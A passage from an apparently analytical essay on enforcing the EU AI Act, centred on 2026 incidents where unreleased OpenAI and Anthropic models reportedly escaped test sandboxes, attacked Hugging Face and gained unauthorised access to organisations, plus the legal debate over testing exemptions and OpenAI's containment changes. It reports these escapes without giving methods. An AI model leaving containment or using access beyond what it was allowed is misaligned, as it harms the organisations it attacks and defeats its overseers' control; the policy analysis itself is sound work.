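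Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of the two companies, according to Stanciuc. The Commission had not opened the investigations or found that either company had broken the law. An open letter that Uuk summarises asks the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Christoph cites a recommendation for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, more than four times the 36 people in the evaluation unit. More inspectors would make violations more likely to be detected, and so make real compliance more valuable.

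### Does the law cover testing?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and attacked Hugging Face. In a similar incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Investigations are likely, but the AI Act may not cover these models because they were still in testing.

The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The exemption is meant to respect scientific freedom and avoid undermining research (Recital 25). Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but the Act doesn't specify what happens when a supposedly contained test reaches the real world by accident.

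Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as having entered service. A Commission official replied that the office won't enforce the Act during testing but can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to that of a virus from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny. The Commission also told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Apollo Research has similarly argued that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally.

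Scannell's reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, because a company that loses control of a test hasn't offered anybody a product. But it would leave a strange gap, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" whenever an experimental agent escapes. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks lawmakers should change the Act if the exemption really is that broad. He also thinks the Commission's plan to judge each case separately doesn't give companies enough certainty.

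Reporting duties have the same problem. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

The answer affects demand for better sandboxes and monitoring. If the Act doesn't cover escapes, it gives companies little reason to improve containment before release, when they know least about a model. Computer-crime law and liability would still apply, but mostly after someone had suffered harm. Scannell also told MLex that the AI Office can't restrict a model's availability on the European market. But according to Christoph, Article 93 lets the office require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That threat may matter more to a company than a fine, though it matters less if the company never planned to release the model in its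 current form.

### Was it the law or the incidents?

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows how hard it is to identify the effect of a law. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

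*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes OpenAI then made. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

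Few regulations have created this much demand for safety techniques, and the company's own incidents are enough to explain it. The September pause followed a specific failure, and no regulator is known to have ordered it. The August pause came six days before the AI Office sent its first requests.

The law may still have contributed. The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Its power to fine them began two days later. The Code of Practice also calls for companies to justify why a model's risks are acceptable, which resembles a safety case. OpenAI might have responded less thoroughly, or less publicly, if it had expected no questions from regulators. The timing doesn't show whether the law contributed, because the incidents both alarmed the company and drew the regulators' attention.

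Comparing companies or duties that the law treats differently would provide better evidence. Suppose companies that signed the Code of Practice went from two outside evaluations per model to six, while companies that didn't sign went from one to four. The signatories would have added only one more evaluation per model than the others, so the code could have caused at most one of their four added evaluations. It might not have caused even that one, because companies that already planned more testing may have been more willing to sign.

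Changes to deadlines may be more useful evidence. If companies cut spending on the safety of hiring software after the EU postponed the high-risk duties, while spending on general-purpose models kept rising, the deadline probably mattered. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when the car deadlines were delayed. Researchers could also look for safety measures that companies adopt only for European customers, or only for models just above the threshold of 10^25 operations. Companies' internal budgets and emails would be the most direct evidence, and an investigation might reveal some of them.

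### Evidence first or rules first?

Some people think governments should wait for better evidence about AI's risks before they regulate. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, for example, he objected that the bill was not informed by an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. A premature rule can force companies to buy the wrong technique, and can be hard to repeal once auditors and consultants depend on it.

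*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, replies that a very high standard of proof makes governments neglect risks that are hard to study. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s also called for more evidence, partly to delay regulation. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and have little reason to publish evidence that might justify regulating them. The paper therefore argues that the first rules should produce evidence, and proposes 15 goals for such rules.

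In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues take a position close to this one. They write that evidence should inform policy and that policy should also speed up the production of evidence. They support testing before release, more transparency, and legal protection for independent researchers. Bommasani was a lead writer of the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto, and SB 53 follows much of that report's advice on disclosure.

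The remaining disagreement is about how much a government should require before the evidence is available. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell are more worried that a demand for proof will become an excuse for delay, while Bommasani and colleagues care more about basing each rule on scientific understanding. A disclosure rule is fairly safe on either view, because it imposes little burden and a government can tighten it later. But New York City's audit disclosures were also a light requirement, and they produced hardly any evidence because nobody checked who had to publish them.

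Whether regulation should come before the technique probably depends on whether inspectors can measure the result. They can check whether an agent gets out of its sandbox, so governments could set a demanding containment standard now and let companies find the method, as Congress did with car exhaust. A similar standard for hidden deception would mostly create demand for documents. Until researchers have a better test for deception, governments would do more good by requiring access and paying for the research.
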